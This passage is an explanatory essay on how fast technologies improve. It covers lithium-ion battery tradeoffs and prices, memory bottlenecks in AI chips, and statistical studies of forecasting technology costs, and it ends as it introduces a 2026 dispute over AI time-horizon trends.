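A battery that stored more energy but caught fire or wore out in a month would be useless in a phone. Lithium metal was the obvious negative electrode in the 1970s and 1980s, because it holds 3,860 mAh per gram. But it can grow metal branches that reach the other electrode, short-circuit the cell and start a fire. Moli Energy recalled all its lithium-metal batteries after several fires. The first commercial lithium-ion cells instead used petroleum coke, a form of carbon that has about a twentieth of the capacity. It was chosen because it could take up and release lithium repeatedly without falling apart.

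Designing a cell to charge fast also reduces the energy it stores per kilogram. Some high-power cells replace graphite with lithium titanate, which reacts less with the electrolyte. However, lithium titanate holds only 170 mAh per gram and lowers the cell's voltage to about 2.3 volts. According to Frith and colleagues, the resulting cells store less than 100 Wh/kg. Even with the same materials, a thicker electrode coating stores more energy per kilogram of cell but charges more slowly, because the ions have further to travel.

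The main problem with silicon is cycle life, the number of times a battery can be charged and discharged before it loses too much capacity. Silicon swells to more than three times its volume as it fills with lithium and shrinks again as it empties, which damages the electrode. Cells with silicon electrodes from the company Amprius reached 360 to 500 Wh/kg but lasted 200 to 1,200 cycles. A phone charged daily would go through 200 cycles in under seven months.

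Cells that store less energy per kilogram can still make a competitive battery pack. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells store only about 160 Wh/kg, but they tolerate heat well, so engineers can use large cells and fit them tightly together. In such packs, cells take up 64% of the volume, compared with 35% to 40% in a standard pack, and the whole pack stores about 135 Wh/kg. Better packing increases a car's range just as better chemistry would, but a chart of energy per kilogram of cell doesn't show that improvement.

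### Why a new material takes so long

Chemists reported in the 1970s that graphite could take up lithium, but the electrolytes of the time destroyed the graphite. Graphite became practical only around 1990, when researchers found an electrolyte ingredient that forms a protective layer on the graphite's surface. Lithium cobalt oxide took about a decade to get from John Goodenough's laboratory to Sony's first lithium-ion battery.

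Part of the delay arises because laboratory cells differ from commercial ones. Frith and colleagues compare a typical coin-sized test cell with a cell from a Volkswagen electric car. The test cell's negative electrode has more than ten times the capacity of its positive one, compared with 1.04 times in the car cell. The test cell also has at least 30 times as much electrolyte per unit of charge. The extra lithium and electrolyte replace what is lost to side reactions, so a material can seem durable in the test and fail in a car.

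New batteries are also expensive to bring to market. Frith and colleagues estimate that early laboratory work costs 10,000 to 100,000 dollars, while getting cells into large-scale production for a car costs 1 to 10 billion. MIT Technology Review's *Why We Still Don’t Have Better Batteries* (2016) reports that start-ups working on successors to lithium-ion had raised an average of 40 million dollars over eight years, when a small production line cost about 500 million. Carmakers may then test a new battery for years before buying it.

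Qichao Hu, who spent a decade developing a lithium-metal battery, told the magazine that "when you improve one aspect, you compromise other aspects". As in McNerney and colleagues' model, several parts have to change together. A new electrode may need a new electrolyte and a new binder to hold it together, and the developer must then retest the whole cell for safety and lifetime.

Some battery projects fail even with a wealthy owner. The consumer products company Dyson bought Sakti3, a solid-state battery start-up, for $90 million in 2015 and wrote off the investment three years later.

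### Two rates for the same battery

People often claim that batteries have stopped improving, as in Every's headline *Battery Technology Changed the World…and Then It Stalled* (2023). In 2014, Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims made the milder claim that the capacity of the best batteries grew by just a few per cent in a good year. Physics Today's *Can battery technology advance rapidly to “transform the prosperity of the world”?* (2014) contrasts this with an estimate of 5% to 10% by Steven Chu, a former US energy secretary.

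In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) measured both energy and price. They collected specifications and prices for 1,716 cells, along with 25 series of historical prices, which they adjusted for inflation. The table below gives yearly rates calculated from their figures for 1991 to 2018.

| Metric | Change, 1991–2018 | Yearly improvement | Doubling time |
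|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram | 80 to 250 Wh | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Energy per litre | 200 to 700 Wh | 4.7% | 15 years |
| Energy per dollar | about 33-fold | 14% | 5 years |

Lithium-ion batteries have gained energy at 4% a year, which might seem like stalling to someone used to computers. Meanwhile, the price of a cell fell by 97%, faster than the average for the energy and chemical technologies that Ziegler and Trancik used for comparison. Magee and colleagues found a rate of 7% a year for batteries as a whole, which lies between lithium-ion's rates for energy and cost.

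The yearly growth rate of energy per kilogram depends on the starting point. Ziegler and Trancik put the first cells at about 80 Wh/kg, as do Xie and Lu, but Frith and colleagues give 120 Wh/kg for Sony's 1991 cell. Starting from 120 Wh/kg would cut the rate to 2.8% and increase the contrast with cost.

A cell's price per kilowatt-hour equals its price per kilogram divided by its energy per kilogram. Energy per kilogram roughly tripled, which accounts for a threefold drop in the price per kilowatt-hour. The rest of the 33-fold drop, a factor of about eleven, came from a lower price per kilogram. This split is rough because the energy figures are for the best cells on the market, while the prices are averages.

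Manufacturers could lower the price per kilogram despite the electrode ceiling, through larger factories, faster production and cheaper ingredients. Cobalt, for example, makes up 60% of the weight of lithium cobalt oxide but only 6% of a common nickel-rich alternative. At January 2022 prices, using the alternative cut the cost of the electrode's raw materials from $135 to $54 per kilowatt-hour. Demand for lithium-ion batteries also grew from about 30 gigawatt-hours in 2011 to 492 in 2021, which helped pay for new factories. Ziegler and Trancik found that the price fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total number of cells produced, though it also correlated closely with time.

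Buyers also wanted smaller and lighter batteries, and price alone doesn't capture that improvement. Ziegler and Trancik found that price fell 13% a year from 1992 to 2016, but a measure combining price with energy per litre fell 17% a year. They treated a percentage gain in energy per litre as equal in value to the same percentage cut in price, which might suit a phone battery but not one at a solar farm. They suggest that batteries designed for such sites, where weight and volume matter less, could become cheaper even faster.

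Later prices support this. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), an annual survey by an energy research company, found that packs for stationary storage were the cheapest kind for the first time, at 70 dollars per kilowatt-hour. LFP packs cost 81 dollars on average, compared with 128 for packs with nickel, manganese and cobalt. When buyers switch to LFP, both the average price and the average energy per kilogram of cell fall.

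### The price rise of 2026

After adjusting for inflation, the average price of a battery pack fell from 1,474 dollars per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 108 in 2025, a fall of 16% a year (McKerracher, *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, 2025). BloombergNEF expected the price to fall again in 2026, to 105 dollars (EVXL, *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts*, 2025), but its December 2026 survey found that it had risen to 117 dollars, 11% above the forecast. EconoTimes (2026), in *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5%*, calculates the increase from a 2025 price of 111 dollars rather than 108, probably because the earlier figure was updated for inflation.

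The 2026 rise was only the second yearly rise since the survey began in 2010, after one in 2022 when raw materials became more expensive. Most of it had little to do with the technology. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, notes that the survey price includes transport and tariffs, so a new tariff raises it even if the battery is unchanged. Prices rose 16% in North America, where tariffs and local production added to costs, and fell 4% in Europe. Prices for stationary storage packs rose 23%, mainly because Chinese demand exceeded expectations, while those for electric-car packs rose 2%. The cells inside electric-car packs cost 78 dollars per kilowatt-hour, down from 79 a year earlier.

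Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery supply chain research, told Kothari that prices peaked in early 2026 and were already falling again. She expects further but more gradual declines, because prices fall less steeply as a market matures. Even after the rise, packs cost 92% less than in 2010, an average fall of nearly 15% a year. The rise barely changed that long-run rate, but it shows how much a single year's price change can differ from the trend.

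### What is on sale in 2026

Silicon-carbon batteries are already in phones. They mix silicon and carbon in the negative electrode, where the carbon helps absorb the silicon's swelling. The Chinese company Honor began selling a phone with one in 2023. Its battery held 5,450 mAh, 7% more than the 5,100 mAh ordinary battery in the version sold abroad.

The electrode calculation gives a similar result. Frith and colleagues expected blends of graphite and silicon-carbon to hold 500 to 550 mAh per gram. Pairing such a blend with the same cobalt-oxide electrode as before raises the pair's charge per gram by 8% to 10%. If a phone is advertised with a much larger battery, the rest of the gain must come from something else, such as a better positive electrode or more space inside the phone. Carmakers have been slower to adopt large amounts of silicon, although Tesla and others have long used a few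 per cent of silicon oxide in their batteries. At the end of 2025, BloombergNEF still listed silicon negative electrodes as an emerging technology.

Sodium-ion batteries are also on the market, mainly in China. They work like lithium-ion batteries but use sodium, which is far more abundant than lithium. A sodium atom weighs over three times as much as a lithium atom, so the main attraction is the promise of lower cost, not higher energy per kilogram. So far, though, sodium-ion cells cost more than LFP cells. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF priced sodium-ion cells for the first time in 2026 and found an average of 80 dollars per kilowatt-hour in China, compared with 58 for LFP cells. The gap may narrow because sodium-ion factories are new and LFP factories have had years to cut their costs, but LFP prices may keep falling as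 well.

Solid-state batteries replace the liquid electrolyte with a solid one, which could make lithium-metal electrodes safe enough to use. Small ones have been on sale for years in medical devices, and some city buses use a polymer version that has to be kept at 50 to 80 °C. Carmakers want a large cell that works at room temperature, which is not yet an ordinary product. *Leading the Pack* (Bergschneider, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a review of batteries for humanoid robots, describes solid-state batteries as "still in development", with a limited number of prototypes approaching commercial use. Announcements can be hard to interpret because the industry has no agreed definition of a solid-state battery and some designs also contain liquid.

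Frith and colleagues expected the first commercial solid-state cells for cars to store at least 350 Wh/kg, about 30% more than the best mass-produced cells of early 2023. Lithium-ion batteries would take about six years to improve that much at their long-run rate of improvement of 4.3% a year.

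## Unequal progress among the parts of a computer

The parts of a single computer also improve at different speeds. Over about 20 years, the arithmetic circuits in servers became 60,000 times as fast, while the memory that supplies them with data became only 100 times as fast. Most tasks need both, so neither figure shows how much faster the whole computer became.

### When every metric improved together

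Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why shrinking transistors improved nearly every metric of a chip at once. Engineers call the pattern Dennard scaling, and it lasted about three decades.

Suppose engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor of s. The transistor then covers 1/s² of its former area. Its capacitance C, which determines how much charge it moves each time it switches, falls to 1/s of its old value, and it can switch s times as often. The power it uses for switching is proportional to

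C × V² × f

where V is the voltage and f is the switching frequency. This falls to (1/s) × (1/s²) × s = 1/s² of its old value. But s² times as many transistors now fit on the chip, so the chip as a whole gives off as much heat as before. With s = 1.4, each new generation had twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, for the same power.

By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage because at very low voltages a transistor never switches off completely, and the leaking current wastes power and heats the chip. If transistors shrink while the voltage stays the same, their capacitance falls by the same factor as their switching frequency rises, so each one uses as much power as before. Since each generation fits twice as many transistors into the same area, the heat from each square millimetre doubles.

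Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. A processor's performance on a single stream of instructions grew by 52% a year in the 1980s but only 3% a year by 2018, according to Peake in *AI Chip Architectures*. Its doubling time rose from under two years to 23 years.

Transistors kept shrinking, and designers found other uses for them. They put several processor cores on one chip, which helps when software can divide its work among them. They also built circuits for particular jobs. Peake reports that Google's first AI chip ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor and 80 times the energy efficiency. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, started from graphics processors designed to shade pixels. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes how every Nvidia generation since 2017 has added AI circuits to fix a bottleneck that the previous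 one exposed.

Lower-precision arithmetic brought another large gain. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, but circuits for 4-bit numbers are much smaller. Nvidia's GB300 is an AI accelerator, a chip built for AI work and sold mainly to data centres. It performs 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 5,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. All three count as FLOP, so a chart of peak speeds can rise sixfold just because the numbers became less exact. This source of progress is running out, because going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit.

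### The memory wall

A processor can only calculate with data that has reached it. In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted that slow memory would come to limit fast processors, a limit they called the memory wall. For example, a program might find 80% of the data it needs in a cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip, and have to fetch the other 20% from the main memory chips, known as DRAM. If each fetch from DRAM takes 50 clock cycles, the program spends an average of ten cycles per item waiting for DRAM, however fast the processor does arithmetic.

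*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the parts had diverged by fitting trends to server hardware from the late 1990s onwards and to the memory capacity of AI accelerators. The table below compares those rates with the change from Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, to the GB300, launched about three years later. The newer figures come mainly from *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Bandwidth is the amount of data that can move each second.

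| Metric | Historical gain every two years | H100 to GB300 | The same gain per two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, any precision | 3.0× | 7.5× | 3.8× |
| Peak arithmetic, 8-bit only | – | 2.5× | 1.8× |
| Memory capacity | 2× | 3.5× | 2.3× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 2.4× | 1.8× |
| Bandwidth of links between chips | 1.4× | 2× | 1.6× |

At a fixed precision of 8 bits, memory bandwidth has recently kept up with arithmetic. Arithmetic pulled ahead with the move to 4-bit numbers, which also helped memory because each number takes half as long to transfer. Using 4-bit numbers, the GB300's memory delivers 4.8 times as many numbers per second as the H100's does using 8-bit numbers, while its arithmetic is 7.5 times as fast.

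Two chips from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and the GB300 also combines two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one. But AMD's chips show a similar gap. From the MI300X to the MI355X, peak arithmetic at the lowest available precision rose 3.8-fold, while memory capacity and bandwidth both rose by half.

Older comparisons often show memory lagging even further behind. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) puts yearly gains since the 1980s at 60% for computing power and 7% for memory performance, whereas Gholami and colleagues' figure for memory bandwidth works out to 26% a year. The 7% figure probably describes latency, the wait before the first data arrives, which has been harder to improve than bandwidth.

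Slow memory especially affects language models because they produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Gholami and colleagues compared GPT-2, which generates text this way, with BERT-Base, a model of similar size that processes a whole text at once. On the same Intel processor and for texts of equal length, the two needed about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took far longer. It had to load its parameters again for every token, so it did very little arithmetic per byte of data.

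### Amdahl's law

How much does a faster part speed up the whole? The computer architect Gene Amdahl set out the reasoning in 1967. If a fraction p of a task's time goes to a part that becomes n times as fast, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast. Suppose half of the time goes to arithmetic and half to moving data. Making arithmetic ten times as fast then speeds up the task by 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times. Moving data now takes 91% of the remaining time, so a second tenfold improvement in arithmetic adds only another 9%. Even infinitely fast arithmetic could not do better than double the original speed.

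Amdahl wrote about computers that divide work among several processors, and his law also limits how much extra cores can speed up a program. If 5% of a program's running time goes to steps that must happen one after another, no number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast.

Combining the law with Gholami and colleagues' rates shows how progress on a task can slow even while each part of the computer improves at a steady rate. If a task initially spends half its time on arithmetic and half on memory transfer, and arithmetic speed grows threefold and memory bandwidth 1.6-fold every two years, the task runs 2.1 times as fast after the first two years. The gain per two years soon falls towards 1.6-fold. After 20 years the task runs about 220 times as fast, although the machine's arithmetic is 59,000 times as fast.

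The law assumes that a computer does the two kinds of work one after the other. Many computers load the next batch of data while still calculating with the previous one, so the total time is roughly that of whichever step takes longer. The task split evenly between loading and calculating would then take half as long, and faster arithmetic would not shorten it further.

### Ways around a slow part

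Designers can reduce the load on a slow part without making it faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits each. In the example, the model runs on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, the GB300's predecessor, and answers an 8,000-token prompt with 1,000 tokens.

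For a single user, the arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds and moving the data takes about 870 milliseconds, mostly because the rack reads the parameters again for every token of the answer. But the rack can serve many users with each read. With about 870 users at once, arithmetic and data movement both take 1.3 seconds, and the rack produces almost 600 times as many tokens per second as for one user. With more users than that, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and faster memory would not help.

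These times assume that the hardware runs at its advertised speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The second figure also includes the effect of communication delays between chips.

Other methods do more arithmetic in order to move less data. Kimi K2.6 stores its notes on the conversation in a compressed form, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic in one step of the model but greatly reduces the data it reads. During training, developers can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Gholami and colleagues report that this can cut the memory for these results to a fifth, with 20% more arithmetic.

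In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and a large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model reads its parameters once instead of several times. This makes generating the answer about three times as fast. It doesn't speed up processing the prompt, so Epoch AI estimates an overall speedup of 1.6 to 2 times, roughly in line with Amdahl's law.

Hardware designers have also moved memory closer to the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside the processor in the same package, where thousands of short connections can carry data in parallel. Caches are closer still, on the processor chip itself, and hold data that the processor will reuse. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that fetching data from DRAM takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from on-chip memory.

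A manufacturer can also buy more of the slow part. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, and 43% more bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the industry's spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while the chips that do the arithmetic stayed at 13% to 14%. Partly as a result, the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown about 4.1 times a year, faster than their total compute, which has grown 3.4 times a year. The drawback is that AI now depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which ran short in 2026.

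*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models how fast a language model can write for one user when developers spread it over many chips. For models that use all their parameters for every token, the speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, according to Epoch AI's summary. Memory bandwidth would have to increase eightfold to double the speed, partly because the chips also have to wait for messages from one another.

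### An index of what chips can do for agents

Because peak arithmetic is a poor guide, Epoch AI now rates chips by how much AI work they can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November. For a fixed inference workload (running a trained model), the index models how arithmetic, memory and communication between chips together limit each system, and expresses the result relative to a GB300's capacity.

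Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, but only 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed.

A system can improve far more than any of its parts if the old version was close to a limit. Kimi K2.6 needs 500 GB for its parameters. Eight H100s, the usual group, hold 640 GB, which leaves 17.5 GB per chip for users' conversations. A rack of 72 GB300s holds about 20,000 GB, which leaves 271 GB per chip. Memory per chip grew 3.5-fold, but the amount left for conversations grew more than 15-fold. An agent's conversation can reach 128,000 tokens and take up about 4 GB, so this space largely determines how many agents a chip can serve.

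The number of chips in a group affects the capacity of each chip. GB300s and B300s have very similar processors, but on the index, GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s, which come in groups of eight. The group of 72 needs only one copy of the model's parameters, and its fast links let all the chips share the work.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can run at once without becoming too slow. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of 41.

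The ratio depends heavily on the model. In NVIDIA's own tests, the GB300 produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200 for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times as much for one with 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model would need 1,400 GB of memory, more than the 1,128 GB that eight H200s hold.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales data to estimate how fast the world's capacity grew. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The gap can arise just because newer chips make up more of the total. For example, a company might have 100 H100s and 25 GB300s and buy another 104 GB300s. Its 8-bit compute grows 2.6-fold if a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, and its capacity for running agents grows 4.6-fold if a GB300 counts as 25. The world's stock includes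 many other chips, but the mechanism is the same.

Better software can increase capacity without new chips. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, which ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300 chips. Without extra storage, 60% of the work of processing prompts went into recalculating intermediate results for text the system had already processed. Saving those results on shared flash storage raised output 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, so it had reason to choose a favorable case, but agents do reprocess the same growing conversation at every step.

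### Errors in both directions

A single component's trend can therefore overstate or understate a system's progress. In the 20-year example based on Gholami and colleagues' rates, judging the machine by its arithmetic would overstate its progress by a factor of about 270. Judging the GB300 by its 8-bit arithmetic understates its gain over the H100 for running agents by a factor of ten.

Extrapolating from the slowest-improving part can also be misleading. In May 2026, Epoch AI projected that the world's capacity to run a fixed model would grow 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as total compute, because compute was growing more slowly than memory bandwidth. Six months later, it found that capacity for agents had grown much faster than compute. The two estimates cover different chips and workloads, so the second does not refute the first. But world totals of compute and bandwidth don't capture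 whether a chip has room for another conversation, or whether it belongs to a group of eight or 72 chips.

Even measurements of the whole system depend on how people use it. In a November 2026 test that Nexithon Technologies describes, a rack of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, produced about 48,900 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 tokens per second for each user. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, but the rack produced 804 in total. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin produces up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as a GB300 rack when each user gets 160 tokens per second. The gain could be very different for a customer content with 30.

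## How far ahead a trend can be projected

A measured rate of improvement helps a forecaster only if it lasts. Researchers can check how often such rates last by hindcasting, or applying a forecasting method to early data and comparing the forecast with what later happened. Two large studies have done this for technologies as different as transistors and beer. Both found that costs are usefully predictable, but errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead.

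### Six laws and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy and his co-authors tested six formulas for the cost of a technology. Three of them use a single variable:

- Moore's law: c = B e^(−mt)
- Wright's law: c = B x^(−w)
- Goddard's law: c = B q^(−s)

Here c is the cost of one unit after adjusting for inflation, t is time in years, x is the total number of units ever produced, and q is the number produced in one year. B, m, w and s are constants estimated separately for each technology. Unlike the other two laws, Goddard's law makes cost depend on current output, so a fall in production would make each unit more expensive again. The other three formulas were Wright's law with a one-year delay, a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws, and a combination of Wright's and Moore's.

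The records were 10 to 39 years long and covered chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other products. For each technology, the researchers picked a past year, fitted a formula to the data up to then, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. They repeated this for one starting year after another. They soon dropped the combination of Wright's and Moore's laws, which matched past costs well but whose forecasts had large, erratic errors. That left five laws, with 37,745 forecast errors to compare.

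Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse than the others over short periods, which suggests that producers learn from experience as well as gaining from large-scale production. However, the test gave Wright's law an advantage by using the actual production figures for later years. A real forecaster would have to predict production first, which Moore's law doesn't require because it depends only on time.

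Forecasts from all five laws had errors of similar size. Nagy and colleagues measured error as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and found that its square root started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 a year. A typical forecast is therefore off by a factor of about 1.2 after five years, 1.5 after ten and 2.8 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The costs of beer, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to predict.

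### Why Moore's and Wright's laws agree

The two best laws are hard to tell apart because they coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If production grows as e^(gt), then w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues confirmed that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, and their direct measurements of w nearly matched m/g across the 62 technologies.

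Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if production started growing at a different rate. Suppose a technology's cost falls by about 10% a year (m = 0.10) while its production doubles every three years, as solar panel production did around 2010. Then the growth rate of production, g, is 0.23 and the exponent in Wright's law, w, is 0.43. If production starts doubling every two years, g rises to 0.35, and Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by about 14% a year (m = 0.15). Moore's law still predicts 10%. After ten years, cost would be 22% of its starting value under Wright's law and 37% under Moore's, a ratio of 1.65. A ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.5, so one such case could hardly show which law is right.

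*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law missed in the same direction and by a similar amount in the vast majority of cases. A forecaster who gets the same answer from both therefore has little extra reason to trust it.

### A solar forecast and its outcome

Nagy and colleagues used costs up to 2009 to project that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The ranges show the expected size of the error and are not confidence limits, so an outcome outside them would not be very surprising.

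The forecast was more accurate for large plants than for the home systems it was meant to cover. The paper put the cost of power from industrial-scale systems at about two-thirds that of home systems, which implies 4 cents in 2020, with a range of 2 to 8. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimated the world average for large new plants that year at about 5.7 cents. That is about 40% above the central forecast but well inside the range, and inflation since 2009 accounts for part of the gap. The investment bank Lazard put unsubsidised power from American home systems at 15 cents or more in 2020, which is above the range forecast for home systems. Panels had become cheap, but they made up less than a quarter of the price of a rooftop system.

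Solar costs had risen for a few years before 2009 because materials became more expensive. Nagy and colleagues projected from the long-run trend line, not from the latest price, so their forecast drops sharply in its first year. They assumed that the price rise would soon reverse.

### A random walk with a direction

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made the opposite assumption, that a shock stays in the price for good. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, their model is

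y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

where μ is the average change per year and n_t is a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. A forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest cost and adds μτ. Farmer and Lafond found this more accurate on average than projecting from a trend line, especially over short periods.

The model also comes with a formula for its own errors. If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error in y is

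K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. The τ in the last bracket is there because new shocks keep accumulating, and no amount of past data can prevent that. The τ²/m comes from getting μ slightly wrong, a mistake that the forecast repeats every year. It grows with the square of the forecast's length and shrinks with more data. The fraction in the middle allows for the fact that K is itself an estimate, and it matters only when m is small.

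A product that costs 100 dollars now and gets about 10% cheaper each year, with K = 0.1, has a central forecast of 37 dollars in ten years. The table gives the typical error as a factor by which the true cost could be above or below the forecast.

| Yearly changes in the record | Typical error after 10 years | Range around 37 dollars | Typical error after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2× | 17 to 80 dollars | 4.1× |
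| 30 | 1.5× | 25 to 54 dollars | 1.8× |
| Unlimited | 1.4× | 27 to 50 dollars | 1.6× |

With only five yearly price changes as data, a forecaster can't be sure that the price will fall by much. Thirty changes are enough to remove most of the avoidable error. Forecasts from five changes are even less accurate if shocks last more than a year, and Farmer and Lafond found good evidence that they do. If half of each shock carries over into the next year's change, the error in a ten-year forecast from five changes rises from a factor of 2.2 to 2.7.

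Technologies that improve faster are also more erratic. Across the technologies in the study, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. The product above fits that pattern. If a product's log cost fell by 0.5 a year, about as fast as that of transistors, K would be about 0.4. A ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes would then predict a 148-fold fall in cost, with a typical error of a factor of 22, so the true fall might be anything from 7-fold to 3,000-fold. The forecaster could be fairly confident that the product would become much cheaper, but not about how much. The same problem applies to many AI trends, which are fast and have short records.

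Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting 53 technologies up to 20 years ahead. Once scaled by the formula, the errors followed nearly the same distribution across technologies and periods, so Farmer and Lafond could attach probabilities to forecasts, such as a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They had started with 66 technologies but dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because the full records of those 13 showed no significant improvement. A forecaster partway through those records could not have known which technologies to drop. The formula therefore describes the errors to expect if a technology keeps improving, and does not include the risk that it won't.

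### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A random walk with drift has no ceiling, and neither do Moore's and Wright's laws. The simplest S-curve that has one is the logistic curve

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where y is now performance, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and t₀ is the date at which performance reaches half of L. Long before t₀, the curve is almost the same as the exponential E = L e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

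y / E = 1 − y / L

so the shortfall from the exponential equals the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At a hundredth of the ceiling, performance is 1% below the exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling it is only 10% below.

Suppose one technology can improve tenfold from here and another a hundredfold, and both have followed the same exponential until now. Their current performance differs by about 9%. Earlier measurements differ by even less, and the yearly shocks in Farmer and Lafond's example were as large as that 9%. An analyst can fit a logistic curve to such data and get a ceiling, but a small change in the last few points could move it greatly. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons, warning that small differences in the data "yield wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

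The bend also becomes visible late. A technology goes from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it in only about 3.2 times its early doubling time. That is just over six years if it doubles every two years, and about nine months if it doubles every 89 days, as METR's time horizon has done since 2024.

When forecasters know a trend's upper limit, they usually know it from something other than the trend's past data. Chemists can calculate how much lithium graphite can hold from the ratio of lithium to carbon atoms, without any data on past batteries. In an epidemic, the number of people who can still catch the disease limits the number of further cases, and doctors can estimate that limit while cases are still rising exponentially.

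### Airspeed records

Even a correct ceiling may apply to only one technology. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of airspeed records in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Propeller aircraft got faster for decades and then levelled off, partly because propellers work poorly once their tips approach the speed of sound. Jet engines, which have no such propeller, then raised speeds further. By Alexander's count, three or four generations of technology followed one another, each with its own S-curve. Together they produced a long rise that no single type of engine could have achieved.

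Speeds then stopped rising, and the record for a crewed jet aircraft is still the roughly 3,530 kilometres per hour that the American SR-71 spy plane reached in 1976. Alexander attributes the plateau to two causes: the last type of engine had reached its limit, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to pay for a better one. The second cause matters because faster flight was physically possible, as the rocket-powered X-15 had shown in 1967 by flying at about twice that speed.

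Both simple ways of extrapolating the airspeed record would have failed. An engineer in 1940 who knew the limits of propellers would have put the ceiling far too low. By 1976 the record had risen by about 4.2% a year from 976 kilometres per hour in 1945, and extending that trend would have given a figure far too high: about 28,000 kilometres per hour today, the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

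### The 2026 dispute over AI time horizons

The same uncertainty underlies a dispute over METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. METR's original study reported that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling every seven months. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data support a plateau just as well.

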